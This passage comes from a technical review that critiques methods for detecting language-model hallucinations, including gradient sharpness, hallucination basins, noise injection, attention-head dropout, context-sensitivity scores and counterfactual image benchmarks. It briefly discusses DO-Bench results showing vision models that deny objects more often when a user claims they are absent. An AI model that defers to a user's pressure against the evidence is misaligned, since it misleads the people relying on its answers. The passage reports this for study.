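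The selected questions are less stable than the definition suggests. If every question had produced a single meaning, entropy computed from the same samples would have had an AUROC of 0.5, but a discrete version of semantic entropy reached 0.761 for Llama-3 on Natural Questions. Five samples are a weak filter, since an answer with a probability of 0.9 will be drawn five times in a row 59 per cent of the time. The filter also measures agreement between samples, whereas the definition requires stability under embedding noise.

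The results also depend on how Liew and colleagues marked the answers. On unselected questions, EPGS was the best method in all twelve combinations of model and dataset when they marked answers by similarity of meaning, but in only six when they marked by word overlap with the reference answer. They attribute the difference to valid paraphrases that share few words with the reference. That is plausible, but the size of the advantage remains uncertain. Reference answers can also be wrong. In one of their examples of a stubborn error, the model answers "GED" (an American school-equivalency certificate) to a question about what people earn after graduating from high school. The reference answer, "elementary school education certificate", is no more correct.

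### Does the score measure sharpness or confidence?

Since 1 minus a cosine is never more than 2, S can never exceed twice the size of the clean gradient. That gradient depends on the model's confidence. For an answer of one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the vector of token probabilities and y has a 1 for the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. If the chosen token has probability p_y, then

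1 − p_y ≤ ‖p − y‖ ≤ √2 (1 − p_y)

The length of this vector is between 0.10 and 0.14 at a probability of 0.9, and between 0.010 and 0.014 at 0.99. The gradient for the last block's weights is this vector multiplied by a matrix J, which describes how the weights affect the logits. Other things being equal, an answer with a probability of 0.99 therefore has a clean gradient about a tenth as large as one with a probability of 0.9. As the probability approaches 1, the score approaches 0 unless J grows to compensate, so the most confident misconceptions should be the hardest to flag with EPGS.

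One experiment suggests that EPGS measures more than confidence. Liew and colleagues computed the score from the weights of the output layer, where the gradient is p − y multiplied by the final hidden state. If EPGS worked only by measuring confidence, this version should do about as well. For Llama-2, the output-layer version scored 0.585 on all TriviaQA questions and 0.510 on SQuAD, compared with 0.763 and 0.692 for the last block. For Llama-3, it scored 0.745 and 0.547, compared with 0.813 and 0.774. The matrix J therefore seems to add information about correctness, although that information need not be curvature.

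EPGS also beats a baseline that averages uncertainty over the tokens of an answer, but part of that advantage comes from restricting the check to the entity. Without this restriction, EPGS and the baseline were nearly equal for Llama-2 on SQuAD (0.633 and 0.632), and EPGS fell below the baseline on Natural Questions. For Llama-3, it stayed well ahead on all three datasets. Liew and colleagues do not report results for the obvious control, the probability of the entity tokens alone.

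The paper's strongest evidence is a direct measurement of curvature. It estimates λ_max in Llama-3 for 50 right answers and 50 stubborn errors from TriviaQA, all with a probability above 0.8. λ_max had a correlation of 0.855 with the EPGS score, and its average was 2.5 times as high for the errors as for the right answers. On this sample, the score clearly tracked curvature, despite the gaps in the derivation.

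Confidence also affects curvature, so it could produce some of this correlation. With two possible answers, the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.039 at a probability of 0.98 and 0.095 at 0.95. If the right answers typically had a probability of 0.98 and the errors 0.95, this difference alone would make the errors look 2.4 times as sharp. The full Hessian also depends on J, so the calculation shows only that confidence is a possible explanation for the measured ratio. Repeating the measurement on right and wrong answers with equal probabilities would show whether the errors are still sharper when confidence is the same.

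### How much does the noise contribute?

The theory describes very small noise, but by default EPGS adds noise whose total size is 8 times that of the question's embeddings in Llama-2, 14 times in Llama-3 and 47 times in Mistral-7B. This probably leaves little of the question intact. Liew and colleagues take the method's success with such large noise as a sign that the valleys are wide features of the landscape rather than local details.

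A simpler explanation comes from the formula. They argue that noise adds a random vector to the gradient, roughly at right angles to the clean gradient. If that vector is ten times as long as the clean gradient, the cosine between the clean and noisy gradients is about 0.1 and the score is about 0.9‖g_clean‖. As the noise grows further, the score approaches ‖g_clean‖, which can be computed without any perturbation.

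The method also works with noise a hundred times weaker, so it doesn't need to destroy the question. At that level, the noise is 8 per cent of the size of the embeddings for Llama-2 and 14 per cent for Llama-3. Across the three question-answering datasets, the method scored between 0.757 and 0.785 for Llama-2 and between 0.782 and 0.813 for Llama-3. For Llama-2 on SQuAD, performance ranged from 0.692 to 0.798 across noise levels, with the lowest score at the default setting, although Liew and colleagues describe the variation as less than 2 per cent.

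The paper also tests other perturbations in place of embedding noise. Adding a single space as a prompt gave scores of 0.737 for Llama-2 and 0.815 for Llama-3 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.763 and 0.813 for embedding noise. Paraphrasing the question gave lower scores, 0.699 and 0.762. Randomly switching off parts of the network gave about the same scores as noise. The results for the prompt "Please answer this:" match those for embedding noise to four decimal places in all six columns, which looks like a copying error.

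If a blank space works about as well as noise 14 times the size of the question, the perturbation may not be contributing much. Scoring answers by ‖g_clean‖ alone and by the change of direction alone would test this, but Liew and colleagues report neither result. EPGS may be a good detector that needs only a single gradient, in which case its success would be little evidence that perturbation helps.

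EPGS is fairly fast for a method that uses a model's internals. On TriviaQA with Llama-2, it took 263 seconds, compared with 123 for methods that use only the model's forward computation and over 2,800 for two that analyse the geometry of hidden states.

### Sharpness and truth

Even a perfect measure of sharpness would not reliably distinguish true answers from false ones. Under the paper's hypothesis, an answer is flat when many varied contexts support it. A popular misconception appears in many contexts, so it should also be flat, and EPGS should fail to flag it. The hypothesis describes errors that a model memorised from a few bad examples, which are only one kind of prior-rooted error.

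The check is just as likely to make the opposite mistake and flag a true fact. Liew and colleagues concede that a rare true fact may sit in a sharp valley, because the model can only learn it by rote. They consider it reasonable to flag such facts where mistakes can do serious harm. That may be so in a hospital, but a detector that flags whatever is rare would be worst at checking answers to the questions for which people most need a reference work. The kernel model in the previous section, which stored correct exceptions in narrow spikes, had the same weakness.

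TruthfulQA partly tests how EPGS handles popular misconceptions. EPGS scored 0.670 for Llama-2, 0.699 for Llama-3 and 0.658 for Mistral-7B, while semantic entropy scored 0.416, 0.549 and 0.419. EPGS clearly did better than chance, so either these misconceptions are not as flat as the hypothesis implies or something other than flatness drives the score. Its scores were lower than on TriviaQA, where they ranged from 0.763 to 0.829 on unselected questions. For Llama-3, EPGS scored only 0.01 higher than asking the model whether its own answer was false.

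Two detectors based on the geometry of hidden states scored between 0.34 and 0.39 on TruthfulQA, so they consistently rated misconceptions as safer than correct answers. Reversing the weaker detector's scores on Mistral-7B would give 0.658, the same as EPGS. But a user would need to know in advance that the questions concern misconceptions, because the same detector works without reversal on TriviaQA.

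### Hallucination basins

In a second geometric account, a hallucinating model has stopped responding to the question. *Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) follows the model's hidden state from layer to layer. At each layer ℓ, it averages the hidden states for 1,000 prompts that contain almost no information, such as an empty string or "Hello", to get a reference state μ_ℓ. A hallucination basin is a ball of radius r around that state.

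They call a layer contractive if it brings every state in the ball closer to the next reference state:

‖f(h) − μ_(ℓ+1)‖ ≤ α‖h − μ_ℓ‖, with α < 1

Here f is the function the layer applies to a hidden state h. By Theorem 5.9, a state that enters the basin stays in it through a run of such layers, and after n layers its distance from the reference state is at most αⁿr. With α = 0.8, ten layers reduce this distance to at most 11 per cent of r, and most of what distinguished one question from another is lost.

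The theorem follows from repeating the inequality, so it applies to real models only if their layers contract. Cherukuri and Varshney derive a contraction factor of L_N(1 + L_A + L_F), where L_A and L_F limit how much the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer magnify differences, and L_N is the factor by which normalisation shrinks them. They assume that this product is below 1. If L_A and L_F are both 0.5, normalisation must more than halve every difference to satisfy that assumption. Their test of whether states fail to escape covers one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on one dataset.

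Theorem B.2 is meant to show that the output of a trapped state is insensitive to change, but it only restates the definition of a Lipschitz function. The theorem assumes that g, the function from the final hidden state to the output distribution, is κ-Lipschitz in the basin, meaning that its output changes by at most κ times the change in its input. It follows immediately that shifting the state by at most ε changes the output by at most κε. The proof doesn't use the fact that the state is trapped, so the same limit holds for a right answer wherever g has the same κ. Showing that errors are especially insensitive would require measuring κ and finding it smaller inside basins than outside.

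Together, the two theorems imply that if two different questions both lead into the basin, their states end up within 2αⁿr of each other, so their output distributions differ by at most 2καⁿr. The model then gives nearly the same distribution of answers to both. This could describe a model that names "politician" as the occupation of any obscure person. It also fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that hidden states resemble one another when errors don't depend on the person named. It does not fit the errors they traced to the person, because the hidden states for those errors were as varied as those for right answers.

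### Misconceptions outside the basin

Cherukuri and Varshney acknowledge this limit. Their theory assumes that hallucinations collapse to a state that doesn't depend on the task, and they write that it fails when a model has confident, incorrect memories, such as about what happens when you crack your knuckles. For such questions they propose several basins, one for each misconception, and prove that these divide the space of wrong answers. The proof assumes that the states for each misconception form a separate cluster. It doesn't help distinguish a misconception from the truth, because the truth may have its own cluster too.

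They measured how well right and wrong answers separate by comparing each hidden state with the average hidden state for right answers and the average for wrong ones. The table shows the AUROC at the best layer for HaluEval, a set of questions with right and hallucinated answers, and for TruthfulQA.

| Model | HaluEval questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.727 | 0.607 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.983 | 0.741 |
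| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.986 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.984 | 0.738 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.704 | 0.939 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.571 | 0.944 |

In the four small models, misconceptions are harder to distinguish from the truth than ordinary errors are, as the theory predicts. In the two larger models, the pattern reverses. Cherukuri and Varshney describe the TruthfulQA results as close to random across all models, which is inconsistent with these figures. They tested the larger models on only 1,000 examples each, but the gap is too wide for sample size alone to explain it.

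These scores don't test the basin theory directly, because the centres are averages over labelled right and wrong answers, not the reference states from empty prompts. The very high scores may also reflect the datasets. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, three of the models scored 1.000 at layer 1 or 3, before they could have done much processing, so the wrong answers there probably differ from the right ones in wording or format.

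In another experiment, Cherukuri and Varshney pushed the hidden states of correct answers towards the average for hallucinations while the model was running. This raised the estimated probability of hallucination more than pushing in a random direction did, which they took as evidence that the basin causes hallucination. However, they estimated that probability with a classifier that uses hidden states, so moving a state towards the hallucination average would naturally raise the estimate. Checking whether the model's answers became false would be more convincing. The experiment also used only five prompts.

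### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts predict that noise barely changes the output when a model makes a stubborn error, but they predict different effects inside the model. If basins are the cause, each layer damps the noise, so the last hidden state should move less for an error than for a right answer. If sharp minima are the cause, the noise reaches the last block, and the gradient there should change more for an error than for a right answer.

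In the bound behind EPGS, the matching change in weights, ν, is proportional to Δh, the movement of the last hidden state. A basin that cuts Δh to a tenth would cut the limit on the gradient by the same factor, so an error trapped in a sharp valley could produce no larger a gradient spike than a fact in a flat one.

To decide between them, a tester could compare stable errors with correct answers of the same probability, adding noise much smaller than the embeddings and recording both Δh and the change in the gradient.

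| Measurement | Prediction from sharp minima | Prediction from basins |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the last hidden state | No clear difference | Smaller for errors |
| Change in gradient for a given movement | Larger for errors | No clear difference |
| Similarity of states for errors on unrelated questions | No clear difference | High |

Neither paper makes this comparison. The answer may depend on the kind of error. Default guesses about obscure people could lie in basins, errors that the model memorised from a few texts in sharp valleys, and popular misconceptions in neither.

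To test the last possibility, researchers could train separate models on one, ten or a hundred differently worded texts containing the same false statement, then measure the statement's sharpness in each model. The flat-minima hypothesis predicts that the statement will be flatter in models trained on more of these texts. If so, EPGS would be worst at detecting the errors a model had learned most thoroughly.

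### Adding noise and counting answers

A check can also disturb the network and still look only at its answers. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that many other models would have explained the training data about as well as the trained one. If those models disagree about an answer, the data did not determine it. Ordinary sampling shows only the uncertainty within a single model.

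Training many models isn't feasible, so the method approximates them by adding noise to one. For each sampled answer, it draws a random vector with every entry between 0 and a small maximum, and adds it to the activations in the feed-forward parts of roughly the top third of layers. It uses the same vector in each layer because independent noise partly cancels out. It samples ten answers at temperature 0.5 and computes their entropy.

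The table gives the AUROC with and without noise for three of the six models. The datasets are GSM8K (school mathematics), CSQA (multiple-choice commonsense questions) and TriviaQA.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |

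Noise helped in every case, and on the mathematics problems it did not lower the accuracy of the majority answer. Across the six models, the gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 on GSM8K but from almost nothing to 0.019 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise has more effect on mathematics because uncertainty builds up as the model reasons through many steps. The gains are smallest on TriviaQA, which is closer to the problem of learned errors because the model mostly recalls a short fact.

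They did not test stable errors separately, but their overall results allow a rough estimate. If 40 per cent of the TriviaQA errors were stable and noise helped only with those, the largest gain, 0.019, would correspond to an improvement of about 0.05 on stable errors. A detector that had been guessing on those errors would become slightly better than chance.

Counting answers may limit how well noise exposes errors. In the earlier model with two possible answers and a margin of 6, ten samples include a dissenting answer 2.4 per cent of the time. If noise makes the margin vary from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones, some dissent appears for 13 per cent of wrong answers and 4 per cent of right ones. The AUROC is still only about 0.55, because most of the difference in how much the margins vary doesn't show up in the printed answers.

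### Measuring inside the network

Sample-Specific Prompting, the method in *Shaking to Reveal*, avoids this bottleneck by measuring hidden states directly. The rationale is that bias builds up as information passes through the layers, so the middle layers may be a better guide to truth than the output.

For each question and answer, the language model first writes a distracting "noise prompt". A small two-layer network then adjusts the prompt's embedding to change the model's hidden states as much as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The method records the hidden states with and without the noise prompt, passes both through another small network that amplifies the difference, and uses the distance between the two outputs to separate true answers from false ones.

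*Shaking to Reveal* reports that the method significantly outperforms earlier ones on a range of benchmarks. This overall gain doesn't establish how well it detects stable errors, which would require a test set containing only those errors. As with EPGS, it is also unclear how much the perturbation adds, because the method includes trained components. A network that learns from hidden states could pick up signs of falsehood that were there before any noise, so the fair comparison is with a probe trained on the undisturbed states of the same layers.

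*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a finer measurement, at the level of single tokens. It adds small noise to the embeddings of a whole question and response, and records how much each token's log-probability varies. In one logic puzzle, Alice plays right midfielder and swaps positions with Claire, but the model writes that Claire is now "left" midfielder. Under one draw of noise, the probability of "left" fell from 0.773 to 0.696, and that of "right" rose from 0.222 to 0.295. "Left" was still the most likely token, so a check on the top answer would have missed the change.

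They also tried noise in the direction that most reduces the probability of the whole response. In tests on 300 flawed responses, flagging 10 per cent of each response with this method located the first wrong step 34 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the model and task. Token entropy located it 13 to 25 per cent of the time.

The advantage applies to the step where the reasoning first goes wrong. Wen and colleagues note that a model may write later steps with confidence because they follow from an earlier mistake. Once the model has written that Claire is left midfielder, the final answer only has to repeat it. That answer can then be wrong yet stable under noise because of a statement a few lines earlier, without any learned prior being involved.

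## What does changing the supplied evidence reveal?

The checks in the earlier sections alter something that should not affect the answer, so a changed answer is a sign of error. When a question comes with a document or an image, a tester can also alter something that should affect the answer, and then the sign of error is an answer that stays the same. Suppose a contract gives the buyer 45 days to pay, and a model asked about it answers 30, a common payment term. If the tester changes the 45 to 60 and the model still answers 30, it is not taking the number from that clause.

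This warning is about what the answer depends on, not whether it is correct. If the contract had said 30 days, the model would have been right, but editing the number would still have shown that it ignored the clause. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model relied on a learned prior, since it might have copied the 30 from a different clause.

### How a strong prior outweighs good evidence

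A model can respond to evidence and still give the answer it would have given without that evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two answers after seeing some evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one answer than under the other. Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 for the usual answer, and an image is 20 times more probable under a rarer answer. The odds fall to 99/20, or 4.95 to 1. The probability of the usual answer drops from 99 to 83 per cent, but it remains the more probable answer.

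The top answer does not change here, so a tester has to compare the probabilities to find the fall of 16 points. Resampling is more sensitive than checking the top answer but less sensitive than comparing probabilities. The chance that ten samples all give the usual answer falls from 90 to 16 per cent, so a tester who draws ten answers with the image and ten without it will probably notice a difference.

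Sticking with the usual answer can be reasonable. If the odds of 99 to 1 are right for cases like this one, and the image really favours "five" by only 20 to 1, the usual answer will be correct 83 per cent of the time. It is a poor choice when the model's prior is stronger than the facts justify, or when the model extracts too little from the image. A clear photograph of a five-legged dog should favour "five" by far more than 20 to 1.

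### Scoring a sentence with and without its source

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, used low sensitivity as the alarm for systems that retrieve documents and write an answer from them. A language model reads the finished answer twice, once with the retrieved passages and once without. For each sentence, the detector computes

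gap = average over tokens of [ ln p(token | passages) − ln p(token | no passages) ]

A sentence that depends on the passages should become much less likely without them, so a small or negative gap between its likelihood with and without the passages counts as suspicious. In these tests, one model wrote the answer and a different one computed the gap. The gap therefore shows whether the passages make a sentence more predictable to the scoring model, but not whether the writing model used them.

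The table gives the AUROC for separating unsupported sentences from supported ones. RAGTruth contains summaries, data descriptions and answers to questions; TofuEval contains meeting summaries; and RAGBench contains short answers to factual questions. The two comparison methods read the passages and judge directly whether they support the sentence.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
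| Gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The gap outperformed perplexity, which scored 0.657 on RAGTruth, but did worse than both direct methods on all three datasets. Its main advantage is that it needs less computation. With a small scoring model, it scored 0.717 on RAGTruth using about 1/47 of the judge's computation.

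Bouke attributes the weak result on RAGBench to answers the scoring model had already learned. The odds calculation shows why such answers would be a problem.

| Case | Probability without evidence | Probability with evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer, evidence supports it 20 to 1 | 99% | 99.95% | 0.01 |
| Usual answer, model ignores the evidence | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Usual answer, evidence favours a rival 20 to 1 | 99% | 83% | −0.17 |
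| Answer with even prior odds, evidence supports it 20 to 1 | 50% | 95% | 0.64 |

The gap easily identifies the last case as grounded, but it hardly distinguishes the first two, because a familiar answer is already so likely that the source can barely raise its probability. A detector that flags small gaps will therefore raise false alarms on well-known facts that the source confirms.

The explanation is plausible, but RAGBench also has the longest source texts of the datasets. Bouke had to truncate about a quarter of them, which may have removed some of the evidence. The question format alone does not explain the poor result, since a fuller version of the detector scored 0.80 on the questions in RAGTruth.

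Like any test of grounding, the detector also passes a sentence that faithfully copies a mistake in the source.

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) measures a model's use of supplied documents separately from its use of internal knowledge. It measures document use by a distance between output distributions, and internal knowledge use by how the predicted tokens change from layer to layer. It reports AUROCs up to 13 per cent higher than those of earlier methods based on the same two signals. Heavy use of internal knowledge is a warning sign but does not prove that an answer is hallucinated, because the knowledge may be correct.

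### How much evidence would change the answer?

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, put a number on the information needed to overcome a bias. They remove the evidence for an answer but leave the rest of the prompt as it was, for instance by replacing a value with the word "REDACTED". The probability that the model then gives the correct answer is the pseudo-prior, q. Let p be its probability of giving the correct answer with the evidence in place, and let P and Q be the full output distributions with and without the evidence. Then

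KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ KL(Ber(p) ‖ Ber(q)) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Ber(p) is the distribution of a yes-or-no outcome where "yes" has probability p. The inequality holds because sorting outputs into "right" and "wrong" can reduce but not increase the difference between two distributions.

In their example, the pseudo-prior is 0.05 and the target accuracy is 90 per cent. They give the information required as 2.25 nats, or 3.2 bits, but this is an arithmetic error. The formula gives 0.9 ln 18 + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.95) = 2.38 nats, or 3.43 bits.

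In the earlier odds example, the image raised the probability of the rarer answer from 1 to 17 per cent, a movement of 0.33 nats. Raising it to 50 per cent, where the two answers would tie, takes 1.61 nats. The bound therefore measures how far the evidence fell short of changing the answer, which a check on the top answer can't do.

A pseudo-prior includes every bias that remains in the prompt, so it differs from a learned prior. In one of Karim and colleagues' main tasks, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", adds several hundred tokens of filler, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler and then asks for KEY1. Models often answer with the wrong word. Training has given them no reason to connect KEY1 with "banana", and Karim and colleagues attribute many of these errors to a bias toward recent text.

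The models also sometimes retained the evidence when they answered wrongly. In one setting with Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the last layer recovered the right word in 74 per cent of the cases where the model chose a wrong one, compared with 2 per cent by chance. At twice the distance, this fell to 39 per cent. In another setting, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the number of right answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. An answer can therefore be insensitive to evidence simply because the model fails to use a distant line of the prompt.

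They also use the bound to audit written reasoning. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that a step follows from the passages it cites, first with the passages in place (p) and then with them removed (q). The step passes if

KL(Ber(p) ‖ Ber(q)) ≥ KL(Ber(0.75) ‖ Ber(q))

On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, 21 per cent of cases passed the check. The answers were right in 83 per cent of those cases and in 61.5 per cent of the cases that failed, so most of the answers the check flagged were correct.

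Removing the evidence probably contributed nothing to this result. When p is above q, the left side of the test rises with p and equals the right side when p is 0.75, whatever the value of q. The average q on QuALITY was about 0.04, far below 0.75. The audit therefore in effect tested whether the verifier's confidence was at least 75 per cent with the passages in place, which doesn't require removing them.

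### Disturbing the pathways that carry the evidence

A tester can leave the evidence in the prompt but interfere with how it reaches the answer. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) do this in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, with a method called Attention-Subnetwork Mutual Information (ASMI). Attention heads carry the supplied text to the answer, and ASMI randomly switches some of them off in one layer, about 60 per cent of the way through the network. Each of the layer's 32 heads has a 15 per cent chance of being off, so about 5 are off at a time.

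The method repeats this 40 times for a fixed answer, which gives 40 probability distributions for each token. If p_s is the distribution under selection s, p̄ is the average of all S distributions, and H is entropy, the score for a token is

MI = H(p̄) − (1/S) Σ H(p_s)

Suppose there are two selections and two possible words. If one selection gives the words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.33, so MI is 0.37. If both selections give an even split, the average has the same entropy, but MI is 0 because changing which heads are switched off makes no difference. A semantic version, Sem-ASMI, lowers the score when the selections favour words with similar meanings, such as "sleep" and "sleeping". The score for a whole answer is the average over its tokens.

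ASMI applies to grounded questions, but it treats change as a warning sign, as an ordinary perturbation check does. The rationale is that several attention heads usually carry well-supported information, so losing a few should not matter, whereas an answer that depends on a single pathway is more likely to be wrong. But an answer that never drew on the text may also survive the loss, and would then look safe. Kim and colleagues did not test such answers separately.

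They predicted that the method would work when the answer has to come from a supplied text and fail when the model answers from memory. They tested this on a closed-book version of TriviaQA and three grounded datasets, SQuAD, CoQA (conversations about a passage) and BabiQA (questions about very simple stories).

Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), is based on discarding answers from most to least uncertain and tracking the average quality of those that remain. PRR is the improvement this gives over discarding at random, divided by the improvement from discarding the worst answers first. A perfect ranking scores 1 and one no better than random scores 0 (its AUROC would be 0.5). The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

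| Method | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Sem-ASMI | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Sem-ASMI did best on CoQA and BabiQA and worst on TriviaQA, much as predicted. SQuAD fits the prediction less well, since the simple probability of the answer did slightly better there even though the text was supplied. But for Llama-2-7B on BabiQA, switching off attention heads barely changed the output whether the answer was right or wrong, and Sem-ASMI scored only 0.27, compared with 0.58 for sequence probability.

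A second control, which removed the passages from SQuAD, is less convincing than the paper suggests. With the passages, Sem-ASMI was 0.034 below sequence probability, a difference that could be due to chance. Without them, it was 0.054 below, which was statistically significant. But the two shortfalls are close and their margins of error overlap, so the experiment does not show that removing the passages made Sem-ASMI worse.

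ASMI was most useful on answers that looked confident. Kim and colleagues took the half of the answers with the highest sequence probability, then used either Sem-ASMI or entropy to discard half of those. On BabiQA, this cut the error rate from 16 per cent to 5.6 per cent with Sem-ASMI and 9.2 per cent with entropy. On TriviaQA, it cut the error rate from 34.4 per cent to 14.7 per cent with Sem-ASMI and 13.3 per cent with entropy.

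Answers from memory are not unusually robust to the loss of attention heads. When Kim and colleagues switched off the two or more most important heads for tokens with high scores, the model's prediction changed most often on TriviaQA. But this fragility added no information about errors on TriviaQA beyond what the model's probabilities gave. This may be because extracting a memorised fact requires heads whether or not the fact is correct.

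### Familiar pictures with something changed

Images make it easy to present a model with evidence that contradicts its learned expectations. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test in which five models that take both images and text counted the legs of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They were right 2.12 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs.

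In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 554 pairs of images. Each pair shows the same subject in the same setting, once as usual and once with a part added or removed, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. They made the images with an image generator and checked each pair by hand. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, mostly with reasoning switched off.

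The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the ordinary images to 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. Human accuracy fell from 98.9 to 97.5 per cent, although these figures are majority votes among 25 people and one person would probably do slightly worse. The models gave the usual count for 39.1 per cent of the altered images and another wrong count for 11.4 per cent, so 77 per cent of their errors matched the usual count. This share was still about 74 per cent when the models wrote the number themselves, so the multiple-choice format does not explain it.

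High accuracy on ordinary images is weak evidence that a model is counting. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9 per cent, but got only 47.5 per cent of the altered images right. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, got 64.6 per cent of the altered images right.

Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general term, such as "parrot" with "animal", made almost no difference. The model therefore seems to recognise the subject in the picture and recall the usual count. This is strong evidence for a learned prior, because nothing else in the prompt points to that number. However, Alzahrani and colleagues did not trace the prior to particular training data.

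Models gave the usual count for 64 to 67 per cent of images with a part removed, but for 22 to 36 per cent of those with a part added. A missing leg is easier to overlook than an extra one, which is visible evidence against the usual count. The figures for added parts are still much lower than in the 2025 test. Newer models may be less biased, but we can't conclude that from these results because the two tests used different images and questions.

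Several interventions helped a little. Warning the models that some images were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 3.8 points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted also raised accuracy by 4.3 points and made the usual count 4.8 points less common. A tester could use the blur as a perturbation check and flag any count that changed. This check would probably catch few of these errors, unless many counts changed in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the average.

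### Weak evidence or a strong prior?

A model that gives the usual answer may have an overly strong prior, or it may have got too little from the image. Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold*, write the combination as

P(answer | image, text) ∝ P(image | answer, text) × P(answer | text)

The first factor on the right is the visual evidence, and the second is what they call the linguistic prior. It includes the user's prompt as well as what the model learned in training, so it is broader than a learned prior.

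They argue that models direct much of their attention to the same regions of an image whatever the question, which dilutes the useful signal. Under their Corollary 1, the model's answer approaches the linguistic prior as this signal vanishes, assuming that the visual evidence then favours no answer over any other. The first factor is then the same for every answer and cancels out, leaving only the prior. The corollary does not prove that diluted attention has this effect in a real model.

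In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) vary the pressure in the prompt and the evidence in the image separately. They generated 124 scenes that each contain an unexpected object, and asked models whether the object was there. One part of the study tests every combination of four levels of pressure and three levels of evidence. The prompt either adds nothing or adds that the user suspects, believes or is certain that the object is absent. The image shows the full scene, the object with its surroundings, or the object alone.

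The grid covered four InternVL2.5 models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. The models denied the object less often as the view narrowed, at every level of pressure, and more often as the user sounded more certain, at every level of evidence. The curves were roughly parallel for most of the models, but those for the 4-billion-parameter model converged near the maximum error rate when the user sounded certain.

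The odds calculation predicts something similar. If pressure and evidence each shift the log-odds by a fixed amount, their effects on the error rate are separate in the middle of the range and shrink near 0 and 100 per cent. However, the "prior" here is a sentence in the prompt, so the grid measures deference to the user. A model could reject the user's claim and still fail to overcome its own learned association between dogs and four legs.

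The benchmark gives two summary scores for a wider range of models. PerceptionAbility is the percentage of objects that a model recognises in the two narrower views when the user makes no claim. PriorRobust is 100 minus the average error rate on the full scene across the four levels of pressure, including errors about expected objects edited out of the picture.

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
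|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 87.9 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The models differ much more in the second score than in the first, but neither score isolates the cause of error it is meant to measure. A model that always answered "yes" would get 100 for PerceptionAbility. A model that was unaffected by the user's claims, but missed 30 per cent of the objects present and reported 30 per cent of the absent ones, would get 70 for PriorRobust. The full grid is more informative because it shows how much the error rate rises with pressure.

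Some object hallucinations seem to come from the image itself. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) studied a model's answers to yes-or-no questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present. The model answered "no" to nearly every question when shown a blank image, so a false "yes" went against its default without visual input. When they rotated, cropped or otherwise altered the pictures that had produced a false "yes", the model's preference moved towards "no". They conclude that these errors come from fragile visual features rather than language bias.

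An ordinary perturbation check can catch errors of this kind, because disturbing the picture weakens the false impression. But rotating and rescaling the pictures also often turned a correct "yes" into "no", so a check based on these changes would wrongly flag objects that are really there.

The blank image rules out a general tendency to say "yes", but it can't rule out a learned association between objects. The test uses the part of POPE that asks about objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. A kitchen scene may lead a model to expect a fork, and a blank image removes the kitchen as well as the fork. A better baseline would replace the image with a description of the kitchen that doesn't mention cutlery, then ask the same question.

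## Can removing words from the question expose an error?

A phrase in a question can suggest a wrong answer. In an example from *When the Wrong Key Wins*, a model has to choose between the musicians Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question says that the person is associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Both men were associated with the label, but Clapton was also associated with the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart. The model chooses Clapton. One explanation is that the training text linked the label much more strongly with Clapton, and that this link outweighed the clause that rules him out.

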